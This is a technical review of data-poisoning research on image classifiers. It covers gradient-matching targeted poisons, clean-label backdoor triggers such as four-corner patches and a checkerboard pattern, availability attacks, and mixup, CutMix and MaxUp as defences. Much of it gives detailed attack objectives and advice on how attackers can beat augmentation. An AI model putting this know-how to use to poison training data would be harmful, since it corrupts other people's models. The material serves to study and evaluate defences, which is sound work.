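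The method also works on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million larger photographs. With 0.05% of the images poisoned and changes of up to 8/255, the attack succeeded against 80% of ResNet-18 victims trained from scratch.

The results were weaker when Geiping and colleagues could not see how the victim trained. They altered 0.1% of ImageNet's images by up to 32/255 to attack a single target, then uploaded the dataset to Google's Cloud AutoML, which trains a classifier on a customer's pictures without revealing its methods. The attacker's label came first in one of five runs and was among the top five answers in all of them. The service may have used different augmentation, a different architecture or both, so the test doesn't show which weakened the attack.

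### Poisons for a physical object

Gradient matching crafts poisons against one exact photograph of the target, but a car's camera captures a stop sign from many angles. In *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used about 100 photographs of each of 20 cars, taken during a full rotation. Poisons crafted against a single photograph worked only for photographs from similar angles. In their main experiments, they gave the attacker ten photographs of one car and tested the attack on the remaining photographs of that car.

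Chen and colleagues also changed what the attacker matches. The original attack compares only the directions of the two gradients and ignores their lengths. A correctly labelled picture usually produces a short gradient, because the network already classifies it well, while the mislabelled target produces a long one. A poison's gradient can therefore point the right way and still be too short to outweigh the clean images. If $\bar g_t$ is the average gradient of the ten mislabelled photographs and $\bar g_p$ that of the poisons, the new objective is

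$$\|\bar g_t-\bar g_p\|^2\times\left(1-\frac{\langle \bar g_t,\bar g_p\rangle}{\|\bar g_t\|\,\|\bar g_p\|}\right)$$

The length of the poisons' gradient should matter even more when the victim augments the training data. In the two-dimensional example, breaking the pattern in most augmented views shortened this gradient much more than it changed the gradient's direction.

Matching length as well as direction raised the average success rate over four architectures from 64% to 83% on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisons, pixel changes of up to 16/255, and augmentation by both attacker and victim. More than half of that gain came from one small network with five convolutional layers, where success rose from 30% to 76%. On ResNet-18 it rose from 82% to 90%. On the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, the new objective raised the average over three architectures from about 30% to 38%.

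The attacker computes the target's gradient from unaltered photographs. When Chen and colleagues applied random crops and flips to those photographs to imitate new viewpoints, the attack succeeded less often. They conclude that digital transformations differ from physical ones, so the attacker uses up part of the poisons' limited influence on views that no camera will produce. Shifting a photograph of a car by three pixels, for example, does not reveal the surfaces that someone walking around the car would see.

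They also photographed a cup, a computer mouse, a tripod, a laptop and a keyboard, each in two scenes and from various angles, to vary the background and lighting. The attacker received 20 photographs of each object and poisoned 0.5% of a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with changes of up to 8/255. The victim models misclassified 55% of the remaining photographs as the attacker intended, compared with none without poison. On the full ImageNet, the attack's success rate was 99% for a car and 100% for one of the household objects, but each figure comes from a single trial.

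These poisons were crafted to withstand flips and crops, but some other transformations made them much less effective. When the victim compressed all the training pictures as JPEGs, success fell from 90% to 0.07%, and clean accuracy dropped from 92% to 84%. Reducing the number of colour levels cut success to 2.5% and accuracy to 89%. A Gaussian blur left both almost unchanged. Chen and colleagues did not try including compression or colour reduction when crafting the poisons, so these results don't show how well an attacker who prepared for those transformations would do.

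### When attacker and victim augment differently

An attacker has to guess whether the victim augments at all. Chen and colleagues tested all four combinations with their car photographs and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Victim augments | Attacker augments | Success, matching direction only | Success, matching direction and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 39.3% | 79.4% |
| Yes | No | 38.8% | 62.9% |
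| Yes | Yes | 82.4% | 90.1% |
| No | Yes | 12.1% | 33.6% |

The second and third rows confirm, on a harder task, what Geiping and colleagues found. When the attacker matched only gradient directions, preparing for augmentation more than doubled the success rate against victims that augment their data. Matching lengths as well recovered much of the lost success even without that preparation, which fits the idea that crops shorten the poisons' gradient more than they change its direction.

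In the last row, the attacker crafts poisons to withstand augmentation, but the victim trains without it, and the attack succeeds less often than one that ignored augmentation. This is surprising, because poisons that work under many different crops should also work without cropping. The cause may be the surrogate model, the network the attacker trains to craft the poisons. Chen and colleagues use augmentation both when training the surrogate and when crafting the poisons. A surrogate trained on crops learns different features from a victim trained without them, so the poisons may fail to transfer. Testing the two uses of augmentation separately would show whether this is the cause.

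Chen and colleagues recommend that an attacker who doesn't know the victim's settings leave augmentation off, because the attack then works fairly well either way. That suits a cautious attacker. One who wants the highest average success should compare the odds. Let $q$ be the probability that the victim augments. With the newer objective, the attacker should prepare for augmentation if

$$90.1q+33.6(1-q)>62.9q+79.4(1-q)$$

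which holds when $q$ is above about 63%. For direction matching alone, the threshold is about 38%. Since most image classifiers train with augmentation, preparing for it is usually the better bet. Shadowcast, an attack on vision-language models, which process pictures and text together, shows the same benefit from matching the victim's augmentation.

Attackers can extend this approach to mixup, CutMix and MaxUp, but a backdoor attacker may be able to avoid the optimisation by changing the trigger.

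### A trigger in every corner

In the four-corner version of their backdoor, Turner and colleagues mirrored the patches so that a horizontal flip maps the whole design onto itself.

A crop that cuts off the left edge leaves the right edge intact, and likewise for top and bottom. With a 4-pixel border, each of the 162 versions therefore contains at least one whole patch. Of the 81 crops, 64 contain exactly one whole patch, and the other 17 contain two or four.

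To make the patches harder to see, Turner and colleagues brightened or darkened the existing pixels by 32 levels instead of painting them black and white. They also limited the other changes, which make the picture hard to classify, to a Euclidean norm of 300, or a little over 5 levels per pixel value if spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture.

When the victim used flips and crops, the four-corner attack succeeded for most of the ten classes. On the frog class, its success rate exceeded 80% once the attacker had poisoned at least 300 pictures, or 6% of the class. The success rate of the older, one-corner attack stayed near zero for almost every class and every number of poisons. Since the rest of the method stayed the same, this is good evidence that the one-corner attack failed because of where its trigger sat.

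Turner and colleagues conjecture that augmentation strengthened the four-corner attack because transformed pictures are harder to classify, so the network relies more on the trigger. Another possible explanation is the number of visible patches. Most training crops contain one complete patch, so the network has to learn to fit the label from a single patch, while the attacker presents four at test time. If a single patch adds $r$ to the score for the attacker's class, four could add up to $4r$. Stamping just one corner at test time would help distinguish the two explanations.

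The design also limits the backdoor to attackers who can alter the digital image before the classifier receives it, because the patches sit in the corners of the image and not on the object. An attacker could not trigger the backdoor by putting a sticker on a stop sign, for example.

### A checkerboard over the whole picture

Cropping cannot remove a trigger that covers the entire image. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) slightly brightens and darkens alternate pixels in a chessboard pattern. The attacker adds this pattern to a few pictures of the chosen class, keeps their correct labels, and later adds it to any picture they want the victim's model to misclassify.

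They arrive at the pattern by asking which small change stands out most from the natural variation between pictures. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of pixel values in natural images and $\delta$ is the trigger, they maximise $\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. This quantity is large when the trigger moves pictures in a direction in which they rarely differ. An attacker without data cannot compute $\Sigma$, so Yang and colleagues replace its inverse with a simple model in which neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. They also give all three colour channels the same pattern. For a pattern with value $g_i$ between −1 and 1 at pixel $i$, the problem becomes

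$$\max_g\ \lambda\sum_{\text{neighbours }i,j}(g_i-g_j)^2+\beta\sum_i g_i^2$$

where neighbours share a side and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. No squared difference can exceed 4, and no $g_i^2$ can exceed 1. A checkerboard reaches both limits everywhere, so it is the best pattern whatever the constants are. The attacker needs no surrogate model and no optimisation, and making the poisons takes less than a tenth of a second.

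On CIFAR-10, poisoning 20 of 50,000 pictures with changes bounded by 10/255 gave an average success rate of 95.7% over five runs for the first class. Averages across all ten classes ranged from 90.4% to 96.8%. A single poisoned picture gave a success rate of 74%. A clean model assigned the attacker's class to only 5.2% of pictures with the pattern, so the poisons caused the victims' response. With the same number of poisons and the same bound, the clean-label backdoor of Turner and colleagues succeeded 0.6% of the time.

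Comparisons with other attacks depend heavily on the settings. With 500 poisoned images, Yang and colleagues measured 50.1% for Narcissus, the attack with an optimised full-picture trigger, while Han and colleagues measured 91.2%.

The victims augmented their data, and Yang and colleagues applied the trigger before the augmentation, as a real attacker would have to. They describe the augmentation only as "standard training-time spatial augmentation", but the victims' clean accuracy of about 94.5% suggests flips and crops, as a similar figure did for Han and colleagues' victims. The attack succeeded against these victims, but Yang and colleagues ran no comparison without augmentation, so it is unclear whether augmentation weakened the attack, strengthened it or had no effect.

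### Why a regular pattern survives shifts

The checkerboard pattern happens to suit crops, although crops don't appear in its derivation. A shift by one pixel swaps its bright and dark squares, and a shift by two restores it. A horizontal flip of a picture 32 pixels wide also swaps them. Under the common recipe with a 4-pixel border, 81 of the 162 versions therefore show the original pattern and the other 81 show its negative. The blank border replaces part of the picture in most crops, but on average 87% of the pattern remains, and never less than 77%.

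A linear classifier that works directly on pixels would gain little from this, because the pattern and its negative cancel out on average. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position and then typically sets negative responses to zero. Take a 2-by-2 filter with weights $+1,-1$ in the top row and $-1,+1$ in the bottom row. On a checkerboard with changes of ±10, its response alternates between +40 and −40 from one position to the next. With the negative values set to zero, the average response is 20 for both the pattern and its negative, so the filter can detect the trigger equally well whichever way the crop has shifted it.

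Yang and colleagues compared several triggers with 20 poisons and the same bound:

| Trigger | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Random values on every pixel and colour channel | 0.6% |
| Random bright and dark pixels | 4.2% |
| Checkerboard of 2-by-2 blocks | 33.9% |
| Horizontal stripes, one pixel wide | 58.4% |
| Vertical stripes, one pixel wide | 84.0% |
| Checkerboard of single pixels | 95.7% |

The objective above doesn't explain this ranking well. It gives nearly the same score to random bright and dark pixels, one-pixel stripes and 2-by-2 blocks, because about half of all neighbouring pairs differ in each, yet their success rates range from 4% to 84%. The way the patterns change when shifted fits the ranking better. A random pattern no longer resembles itself after moving by one pixel, while one-pixel stripes either stay the same or turn into their negative. The 2-by-2 blocks come in between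 because they turn into their negative after a shift of two pixels, but match neither the original nor the negative after a shift of one.

Repeating patterns might work better than random ones even without augmentation, because a small filter can detect a repeating pattern at hundreds of positions in a single picture. Running the same comparison on victims who don't augment would show how much of the repeating patterns' advantage comes from surviving shifts.

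Results on other architectures are also ambiguous. With 20 poisons, the attack succeeded 89% to 99% of the time on four convolutional networks, but only 50% and 36% of the time on two vision transformers, which mainly compare parts of the picture with each other. This could mean that the sliding filters in convolutional networks matter for learning the pattern. Yang and colleagues instead suggest that transformers need more training data, and the two transformers were also less accurate on clean pictures.

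### Transformations that average neighbouring pixels

The checkerboard is vulnerable to interpolation. CIFAR-10 crops shift the image by whole pixels, so they don't interpolate, but a half-pixel shift averages each bright square with a dark one and erases the pattern. Rotation, rescaling and blurring also compute new pixels from several old ones.

Yang and colleagues tested blur and JPEG compression as defences. In response to these, they also made a coarser trigger from 2-by-2 blocks and raised the number of poisons from 20 to 100. Training changes stayed at 10/255, and in the last column the attacker doubles the trigger's strength at test time:

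| Defence | Single pixels, 20 poisons | 2-by-2 blocks, 100 poisons | 2-by-2 blocks, doubled at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak blur ($\sigma=0.5$) | 96.0% | 43.5% | 90.9% |
| Medium blur ($\sigma=1$) | 0.7% | 70.8% | 99.8% |
| Strong blur ($\sigma=2$) | 0.9% | 51.3% | 98.4% |
| JPEG, quality 85 | 0.6% | 47.5% | 98.4% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 0.9% | 3.1% | 52.7% |

Clean accuracy under the medium blur was still 93%, which suggests that the victim models were trained on blurred images and not just tested on them.

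How much of the trigger survives the blur explains much of the variation in the table. Each blur replaces a pixel with a weighted average over a 3-by-3 square. The weak blur leaves about 33% of the single-pixel pattern's strength, and the medium blur leaves less than 1%. The 2-by-2 blocks keep about 20% of their strength under the medium blur, but they are harder to learn when there is little or no blur. The extra poisons may also account for part of the recovery, because Yang and colleagues changed the block size and the number of poisons together, and the table doesn't separate the two effects.

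Interpolation may also help explain why the attack needs far more poisons on larger pictures. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, 520 poisons with changes of 16/255 made up 0.4% of the training set but 40% of the chosen class. The attack succeeded 83.8% of the time with these poisons and 59.2% of the time with 460. Yang and colleagues attribute the greater need for poisons to the higher resolution and richer textures. But training recipes for ImageNet commonly rescale each crop at random, which would blur a single-pixel pattern in many of the views. If these victims did the same, a coarser checkerboard might need fewer poisons, but Yang and colleagues tested the coarser pattern on this data set only against blurring, compression and similar filters, with 650 poisons.

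## Mixing images as a defence, tested against attackers

Attackers now prepare for flips and crops, but mixing augmentation is harder to simulate. Most measurements of this defence come from Borgnia and colleagues, who tested mixup, CutMix, Cutout and MaxUp against backdoors and targeted attacks in 2020 and 2021.

### How each method disturbs a poison

Mixup makes each poison fainter but puts it into more of the training pictures. It also disrupts the gradient that the attacker designed for a single picture. Because a network is not linear, the gradient from a blend of four pictures is not the average of their separate gradients, so the poison's contribution may no longer point in the direction the attacker intended.

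CutMix removes part of a perturbation spread over the whole image, but it usually either leaves a small patch intact or removes it entirely. The label depends on how much of the image remains, regardless of whether the patch does.

Cutout does not mix in a second image and keeps the poisoned image's label at full weight, so it should do little to stop a perturbation that covers the whole image.

For MaxUp, Borgnia and colleagues used four Cutout copies of each picture. If the network has begun to rely on a small pattern to fit a poison's label, the copies that hide the pattern will tend to have the highest loss, so MaxUp trains the network on those. If one black square hides the pattern a quarter of the time, at least one of the four copies hides it with probability $1-(3/4)^4$, or 68%.

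In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) propose a defence in which the victim makes poisons from part of each training batch and trains on them with the original labels. They argue that this is equivalent to mixup if the poisons are faint overlays of other pictures. The match isn't exact, because mixup also blends the labels, but the comparison suggests that a mixing method should protect best against poisons that resemble its own output.

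### A patch on part of a class or all of it

For their backdoor trials, Borgnia and colleagues put a random 4-by-4 pattern on CIFAR-10 pictures of one class, at a different random place in each picture, and kept the correct labels. They then put the pattern on test pictures of one other class and counted how many the network assigned to the attacker's class. The 2021 results are averages over 20 runs with different pairs of classes:

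| Victim's training | Attack success, 10% of class patched | Clean accuracy | Attack success, whole class patched | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 45.6% | 94.3% | 98.3% | 85.0% |
| Mixup | 23.9% | 94.4% | 99.8% | 85.3% |
| CutMix | 7.0% | 95.1% | 14.1% | 94.2% |

An accuracy of 94% suggests that all these victims also used flips and crops.

Mixup and CutMix differ most when every image in the class is patched, because they produce different training pictures. If the class is ships, every mixup picture that contains a ship also contains the patch. An even blend of a ship and a frog shows the patch at half strength and is labelled 50% ship. The strength of the patch always matches the weight of the ship label, so the network can predict that weight from the patch alone in every training picture.

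The clean accuracy suggests that the network misclassifies ships without the patch. Ships make up a tenth of the test set, so a network that misclassified every unpatched ship but otherwise performed as in the 10% trial would score $0.9\times94.3\%=84.9\%$. Borgnia and colleagues measured almost the same accuracy without mixing, and mixup hardly changes it.

CutMix breaks the link between patch and label. If the ship keeps a share $\lambda$ of the combined picture, a small patch on it survives with probability of about $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the average weight of the ship label is

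$$\frac{\int_0^1\lambda^2\,d\lambda}{\int_0^1\lambda\,d\lambda}=\frac{2}{3}\ \text{with the patch},\qquad \frac{\int_0^1\lambda(1-\lambda)\,d\lambda}{\int_0^1(1-\lambda)\,d\lambda}=\frac{1}{3}\ \text{without it}.$$

If we ignore partly covered patches, boxes that overlap the edge and pairs of two ships, half of these mixed pictures show no patch. Their labels are still one-third ship on average, so the network has to learn what ships look like. When the patch does appear, the ship label can have almost any weight, which makes the patch a poor guide to the label. Borgnia and colleagues applied CutMix at random during training, so the network also trained on some unmixed patched ships, which may be why the attack still succeeds 14.1% of the time.

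When only a tenth of the ship images are patched, the network can learn the class from the clean ones. In that case, Mixup halves the attack's success, and CutMix reduces it by about 85%.

The size of these effects is less certain than their ranking. In their 2020 trials, with only four runs, Borgnia and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 36% against CutMix when the whole class was patched and 23% when a tenth was patched. Neither paper reports the spread between runs, but it is probably large.

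### Four older attacks

Borgnia and colleagues also tested mixing against the four attacks that Schwarzschild and colleagues had examined, using the same code and 20 trials for each result. The last column gives the earlier results of Schwarzschild and colleagues for flips and crops:

| Attack | No mixing | Mixup | CutMix | Flips and crops, earlier study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 80% | 5% | 5% | 42% to 51% |
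| Convex polytope | 95% | 70% | 50% | 12% to 37% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 60% | 20% | 10% | 11% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 65% | 25% | 15% | 1% |

Feature collision almost stops working. Borgnia and colleagues say this is because the attacker crafts each poison independently, which makes the poisons easy to disturb, whereas the poisons in the convex polytope attack work together. The polytope attack does survive better under both mixup and CutMix. Its results under the two methods differ by only four trials out of 20, which could be chance.

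Borgnia and colleagues were probably comparing mixing with no augmentation, because their attack success rates without mixing are close to what Schwarzschild and colleagues found for victims that don't augment their data, and far above what they found with flips and crops. If so, flips and crops alone do about as well as CutMix against the hidden-trigger backdoor, and better than either mixing method against the polytope attack and the clean-label backdoor. The two studies may differ in other ways, but these trials don't show that a victim who already flips and crops would gain from mixing, except perhaps against feature collision.

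### Gradient matching and the adaptive attacker

The gradient-matching trials avoid this problem because they trained every victim model with flips and crops. Each trial trained a new ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 40 epochs, with 500 poisoned images whose pixels were changed by up to 16/255, and tested one randomly chosen target.

Borgnia and colleagues tried two attackers. The non-adaptive one crafts poisons on a surrogate trained in the ordinary way. The adaptive one knows which augmentation the victim uses and trains the surrogate with it, but does not know the victim's random draws, such as where CutMix will place a box. The accuracy figures come from the 2020 paper:

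| Augmentation added to flips and crops | Success, non-adaptive | Success, adaptive | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 92.08% |
| Two-way mixup | 45% | 72.73% | 91.50% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81.25% | 91.64% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.62% |
| Four-way mixup | 5% | 55% | 87.45% |
| MaxUp with Cutout | 5.26% | 20% | 86.05% |

Some of the paper's success rates can't be averages over 20 trials, as it describes them, because 20 yes-or-no trials can only give multiples of 5%. A rate of 72.73% fits 8 successes in 11 trials or 16 in 22, 81.25% fits 13 in 16, and 5.26% fits 1 in 19. Some runs may have crashed or been left out, which would be harmless if it were unrelated to the outcome, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

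With so few trials, the lowest rates are also less reassuring than they look. For one success in 20, the upper end of the exact 95% interval is the true rate $p$ at which one success or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{20}+20p(1-p)^{19}=0.025$$

The interval for the 5% success rate runs from 0.1% to 24.9%, so the attack might almost never work, or it might work on nearly a quarter of targets. For the adaptive attacks, the interval runs from 32% to 77% against four-way mixup and from 6% to 44% against MaxUp.

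Adapting to the defence helps the attacker most clearly against four-way mixup, where the attack's success rate rises from 1 in 20 to 11 in 20. Chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 800 experiments. The rise for MaxUp is 1.4 standard errors, which is weak evidence that adapting helps there. For CutMix, success falls from 75% to 60% when the attacker adapts, but this is a difference of only one standard error and is probably due to chance. Borgnia and colleagues suggest that CutMix beats mixup against adaptive attackers because the attacker cannot predict which part of the poison will survive. That is plausible, but the gap between 60% for CutMix and 72.73% for mixup is too small to support it.

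Borgnia and colleagues hypothesised that mixing works because clean images dilute the poisons. But the adaptive attacker against four-way mixup changed only the surrogate, while the victim blended the images just as before, so dilution can't account for most of the protection that disappeared. More likely, a network trained on four-way blends learns different features from an ordinary one, so poisons crafted on an ordinary surrogate transfer badly. Dilution may still explain some of the remaining gap between 55% and 90%.

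The 2020 paper describes using the augmentation when training the surrogate, but not when optimising the poisons. A stronger adaptive attacker could also apply random Cutouts or blends during that optimisation, as Geiping and colleagues did with shifts and flips in *Witches' Brew*. The 20% for MaxUp is therefore not an upper limit on what an informed attacker can achieve.

On ImageNet, gradient matching succeeded in nine of ten trials without mixing, five of ten with two-way mixup and three of ten with four-way mixup. The three settings rank in the same order as for the non-adaptive attacker on CIFAR-10, though the confidence interval for the success rate with four-way mixup runs from 7% to 65%.

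### What the protection costs

The title of the 2020 paper promises protection "without an accuracy tradeoff". Two-way mixup, Cutout and CutMix nearly avoid the tradeoff, lowering accuracy by less than 0.6 points in the gradient-matching trials, but the adaptive attacker still succeeds against them 60% to 81% of the time. The two methods that reduced the non-adaptive attack's success rate to about 5% are four-way mixup, which lowers accuracy by 4.6 points, and MaxUp, which lowers it by 6.0. The error rate on clean test images rises from 7.9% without mixing to 12.6% with four-way mixup and 14.0% with MaxUp. Borgnia and colleagues acknowledge the loss for four-way mixup.

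They also credit CutMix with raising accuracy by 9% while stopping the backdoor. This is the rise from 85% to 94% when the whole class is patched, and it mostly reverses damage from the attack. Someone training on clean data would gain much less. When a tenth of the class was patched, CutMix added 0.8 points.

The main alternative to MaxUp at the time was adding noise to the training gradients. With enough noise to cut the adaptive attack's success rate to 40%, that method lowered accuracy to 81.62%, so MaxUp was both more accurate and safer.

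In 2021, Borgnia and colleagues combined MaxUp with random pixel noise, an idea from their privacy theorem for mixup. They report that the adaptive attack failed every time at a noise scale of 16/255. If they again ran 20 trials, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to 17%. Noise also tends to lower accuracy further, whereas two-way mixing often improves it.

### CutMix without labels

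Self-supervised learning provides a better test of CutMix against patches. In this method, a network trains on unlabelled pictures, often by learning to match two altered copies of the same picture. The developer then uses a small labelled set to train a simple classifier on the network's features. An attacker can still plant a backdoor by pasting a trigger onto unlabelled pictures of one category, because the network may learn to group the trigger with that category.

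Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, tested a version called i-CutMix. It pastes a random crop from another picture and asks the network to match the result to both sources in proportion to their areas. They used about 127,000 pictures from 100 ImageNet classes and a trigger covering about 5% of each poisoned picture. The results are averages over ten target categories, with five evaluation runs for each:

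| Network and training method | Share of category patched | Success without i-CutMix | Success with i-CutMix | Clean accuracy, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, MoCo-v3 | 50% | 34.5% | 4.9% | 70.6%, 75.6% |
| ViT-B, MoCo-v3 | 100% | 51.2% | 8.8% | 70.7%, 75.5% |
| ResNet-18, MoCo-v2 | 50% | 14.2% | 2.5% | 50.0%, 55.4% |
| ResNet-18, BYOL | 50% | 42.0% | 7.4% | 66.5%, 67.0% |

ViT-B is a vision transformer, and MoCo and BYOL are self-supervised training methods. The attack loses 82% to 86% of its success in every row, about the same proportion as in the CutMix trials with labels, and here accuracy does improve. Some of the backdoor remains, though, because the defended networks still assign more triggered pictures to the attacker's category than an unpoisoned network does (about 0.5%).

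Tejankar and colleagues tested the components of i-CutMix separately, using the Rottweiler category. The full method cut the attack's success rate from 28.5% to 5.4%. Pasting crops without dividing the training target between the two pictures cut it to 2.1%, but lost most of the gain in clean accuracy. Pasting a black box instead of a crop, as Cutout does, gave a success rate of 26.9%, and pasting a box of random noise gave 29.9%. So the content of the pasted picture provides the protection, and the mixed target mainly helps accuracy.

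They think that pasted crops force the network to use the whole picture instead of small regions. To test this, they took patches from clean training pictures, pasted them onto other pictures and counted how often the network assigned those pictures to the patch's group. Training with i-CutMix reduced the total effect of such patches by 71% for BYOL and 45% for MoCo-v3.

The defence may also work through a simpler mechanism. A crop from a poisoned picture sometimes carries the trigger into a picture from another category. Each picture supplies a crop about once per epoch on average, so this could happen often enough to weaken the link between the trigger and its category. A black box carries no trigger, which would explain why it didn't help. If the network treats the combined picture as belonging entirely to the other category, the contradiction is stronger, which fits the drop to 2.1%.

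Qian, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking*, repeated the test for Rottweilers and judged the attack's success rate under i-CutMix "sufficiently low". They also found that i-CutMix worked well with filters that remove suspected poisons. Without a defence, they measured a success rate of 63.9%, whereas Tejankar and colleagues measured 28.5% for the same category, network type and poisoning rate. The strength of the undefended attack evidently varies a lot between implementations.

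### Other triggers and later tests

*Survey* (2021), a review of augmentations that mix or delete parts of images, draws a broader conclusion from the early trials, saying that backdoor and targeted attacks are "ineffective" against models trained with CutMix and mixup. The polytope attack's 70% and the fully patched class's 99.8% under mixup already contradict this.

Results with a wider range of triggers are also mixed. In *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021), researchers took networks that already had a backdoor and fine-tuned them on clean pictures amounting to 5% of the training data, with either mixup or a 3-by-3 Cutout square:

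| Trigger | Before | After mixup | After Cutout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid (BadNets) | 100% | 68.2% | 28.2% |
| Small optimised square (Trojan) | 100% | 96.2% | 50.2% |
| Small grid, clean-label | 99.2% | 93.8% | 73.3% |
| Noise over the whole picture (Blend) | 99.97% | 99.1% | 15.3% |
| Waves over the whole picture (SIG) | 99.9% | 52.1% | 99.95% |
| Reflection over the whole picture (Refool) | 95.2% | 8.8% | 91.9% |

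The paper concludes that augmentation helps only when the altered pictures resemble the trigger. The reflection trigger fits this conclusion, because it looks like a faint second photograph, which is what mixup adds. The noise trigger doesn't fit, because Cutout reduced that attack more than any other, even though a tiny black square looks nothing like noise over a whole picture. Fine-tuning on clean pictures can weaken a backdoor by itself, and the comparison doesn't include fine-tuning without augmentation. Because the experiment fine-tunes a network that is already poisoned, it gives more evidence about repairing such a network than about training one safely.

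Newer triggers that cover the whole picture, such as the checkerboard, may be harder for CutMix to defend against than patches. Any piece of the poisoned picture carries part of the trigger, and the fraction of the mixed picture it covers equals the weight given to the poisoned picture's label. The same match between trigger and label made mixup useless when a whole class was patched. If that reasoning is right, CutMix should help somewhat when only a few pictures of the class carry such a trigger, and very little when all of them do. Borgnia and colleagues and Tejankar and colleagues tested only patch triggers, so their results can't confirm or rule this out.

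Recent work offers little direct evidence either way. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) compares its method with ten defences published between 2018 and 2025, none of which is a mixing augmentation. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025) uses mixup to spread possible triggers across all classes when only some of the data has labels, but the other two parts of that defence had already cut attack success from 90% to 1%, so mixup had almost nothing left to improve. Testing a mixing augmentation directly would take little work, since *BackdoorBox* (2023), a software toolbox for backdoor research, includes CutMix as a ready-made defence.

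CutMix still protected against patches in the 2023 tests, but its effect on the strongest triggers of 2025 and 2026 is still unknown. More recently, *ARMOR* (2025) tested mixup and other augmentations against availability attacks. They made some protected data sets learnable again but failed against the paper's own method.

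## Poisoning a whole data set against an augmenting trainer

An availability attack usually alters every training image. Each picture still looks normal and keeps its correct label, but it carries a faint pattern specific to its class. The network can fit the labels from these patterns alone, so it learns little about the objects in the pictures and fails on clean images, which lack the patterns. On CIFAR-10, a fully successful attack leaves accuracy near 10%, the level of random guessing.

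Papers on unlearnable examples, which owners of pictures make to prevent unauthorised training, often call the owner the defender and the trainer the attacker. The victim is whoever trains on the pictures, regardless of the owner's motive.

### Three ways to make a false cue

*Unlearnable Examples* (2021) introduced error-minimising noise. The owner alternates between training a surrogate model and adjusting the noise $\delta_i$ on each image to lower the surrogate's loss:

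$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(F(x_i+\delta_i,\theta),\,y_i)$$

When an image's loss is close to zero, its gradient is also small, so the network learns little more from it.

To make error-maximising noise, the owner trains the surrogate on clean images, freezes it, and looks for the noise that raises its loss the most. This noise might add faint features to a picture of a ship that the surrogate associates with trucks. Because the label is still "ship", the victim's network can learn to treat truck features as a sign of a ship. In a variant called targeted adversarial poisoning (TAP), the owner chooses the wrong class in advance.

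Autoregressive noise doesn't require a surrogate. In *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) compute each pixel of the noise from its neighbours. They fill the first two rows and columns with random numbers, then slide a 3-by-3 window across the picture and calculate its last pixel as a weighted sum of the other eight. Each class has its own weights for each colour channel.

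In a one-dimensional version, suppose the rule for ships is that each number is the average of the previous two. Starting from 8 and −4 gives 8, −4, 2, −1, 0.5, while starting from 2 and 6 gives 2, 6, 4, 5, 4.5. A filter with weights 0.5, 0.5 and −1 gives zero at every position in both sequences, although they look unrelated. A network with such filters can therefore recognise the class even though the noise is different in every picture. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set the weights of a three-layer network by hand to show that it can classify the noise perfectly.

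In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested whether trained networks rely on the noise. They added noise from randomly chosen training images to clean test images and checked whether the network's prediction matched the class of the noise. It matched 99.5% of the time for autoregressive noise and 96.4% for their own method (PIL), which uses a linear classifier as the surrogate. But it matched only 18% of the time for robust error-minimising noise, a version designed to withstand adversarial training, so a simple cue doesn't explain how every method works.

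*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader explanation, that effective noise reduces the mutual information between a network's features for clean and perturbed pictures, meaning that one set of features reveals less about the other. Across ten kinds of noise, larger reductions tended to accompany larger losses of accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.78. The correlation drops to 0.57 when plain random noise and the paper's own method are excluded, so the evidence is weaker for the existing methods.

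### Why ordinary augmentation leaves the cue in place

Augmentation can stop a small number of targeted poisons by moving their features or blending them with clean images. An availability attack poisons the whole data set, so there are no clean images to blend in, and the poisons don't have to hit an exact position in feature space. The attack only needs some version of the cue to help the network predict the training labels, and every training batch contains dozens of examples.

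Mixup even keeps the cue in proportion to the label. Blending two perturbed images gives

$$\lambda(x_i+\delta_i)+(1-\lambda)(x_j+\delta_j)=\big[\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j\big]+\big[\lambda\delta_i+(1-\lambda)\delta_j\big]$$

with the label $\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$. Suppose a linear filter responds with 1 to ship noise and 0 to frog noise. On a blend of 70% ship and 30% frog, it responds with 0.7, which is exactly the weight of the ship label. Mixup failed for the same reason when every image in a class carried a patch. CutMix stopped that patch, but it can't separate noise that covers the whole picture from the label, because each pasted piece brings its own noise.

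The autoregressive cue also survives these changes. The ship filter gives zero on ship noise of any strength and responds to frog noise in proportion to the frog's share of the blend. A flip reverses the pixel order, but a mirrored filter gives zero on the mirrored noise, so the network needs only one more filter for each rule.

The attack does need nearly all of the data. Liu and colleagues found that the average gradients of perturbed and clean images are nearly perpendicular. If a share $\alpha$ of the images is perturbed, a small training step of size $\eta$ then changes the loss $L_c$ on the clean images by about

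$$-\eta(1-\alpha)\,\|\nabla_\theta L_c\|^2$$

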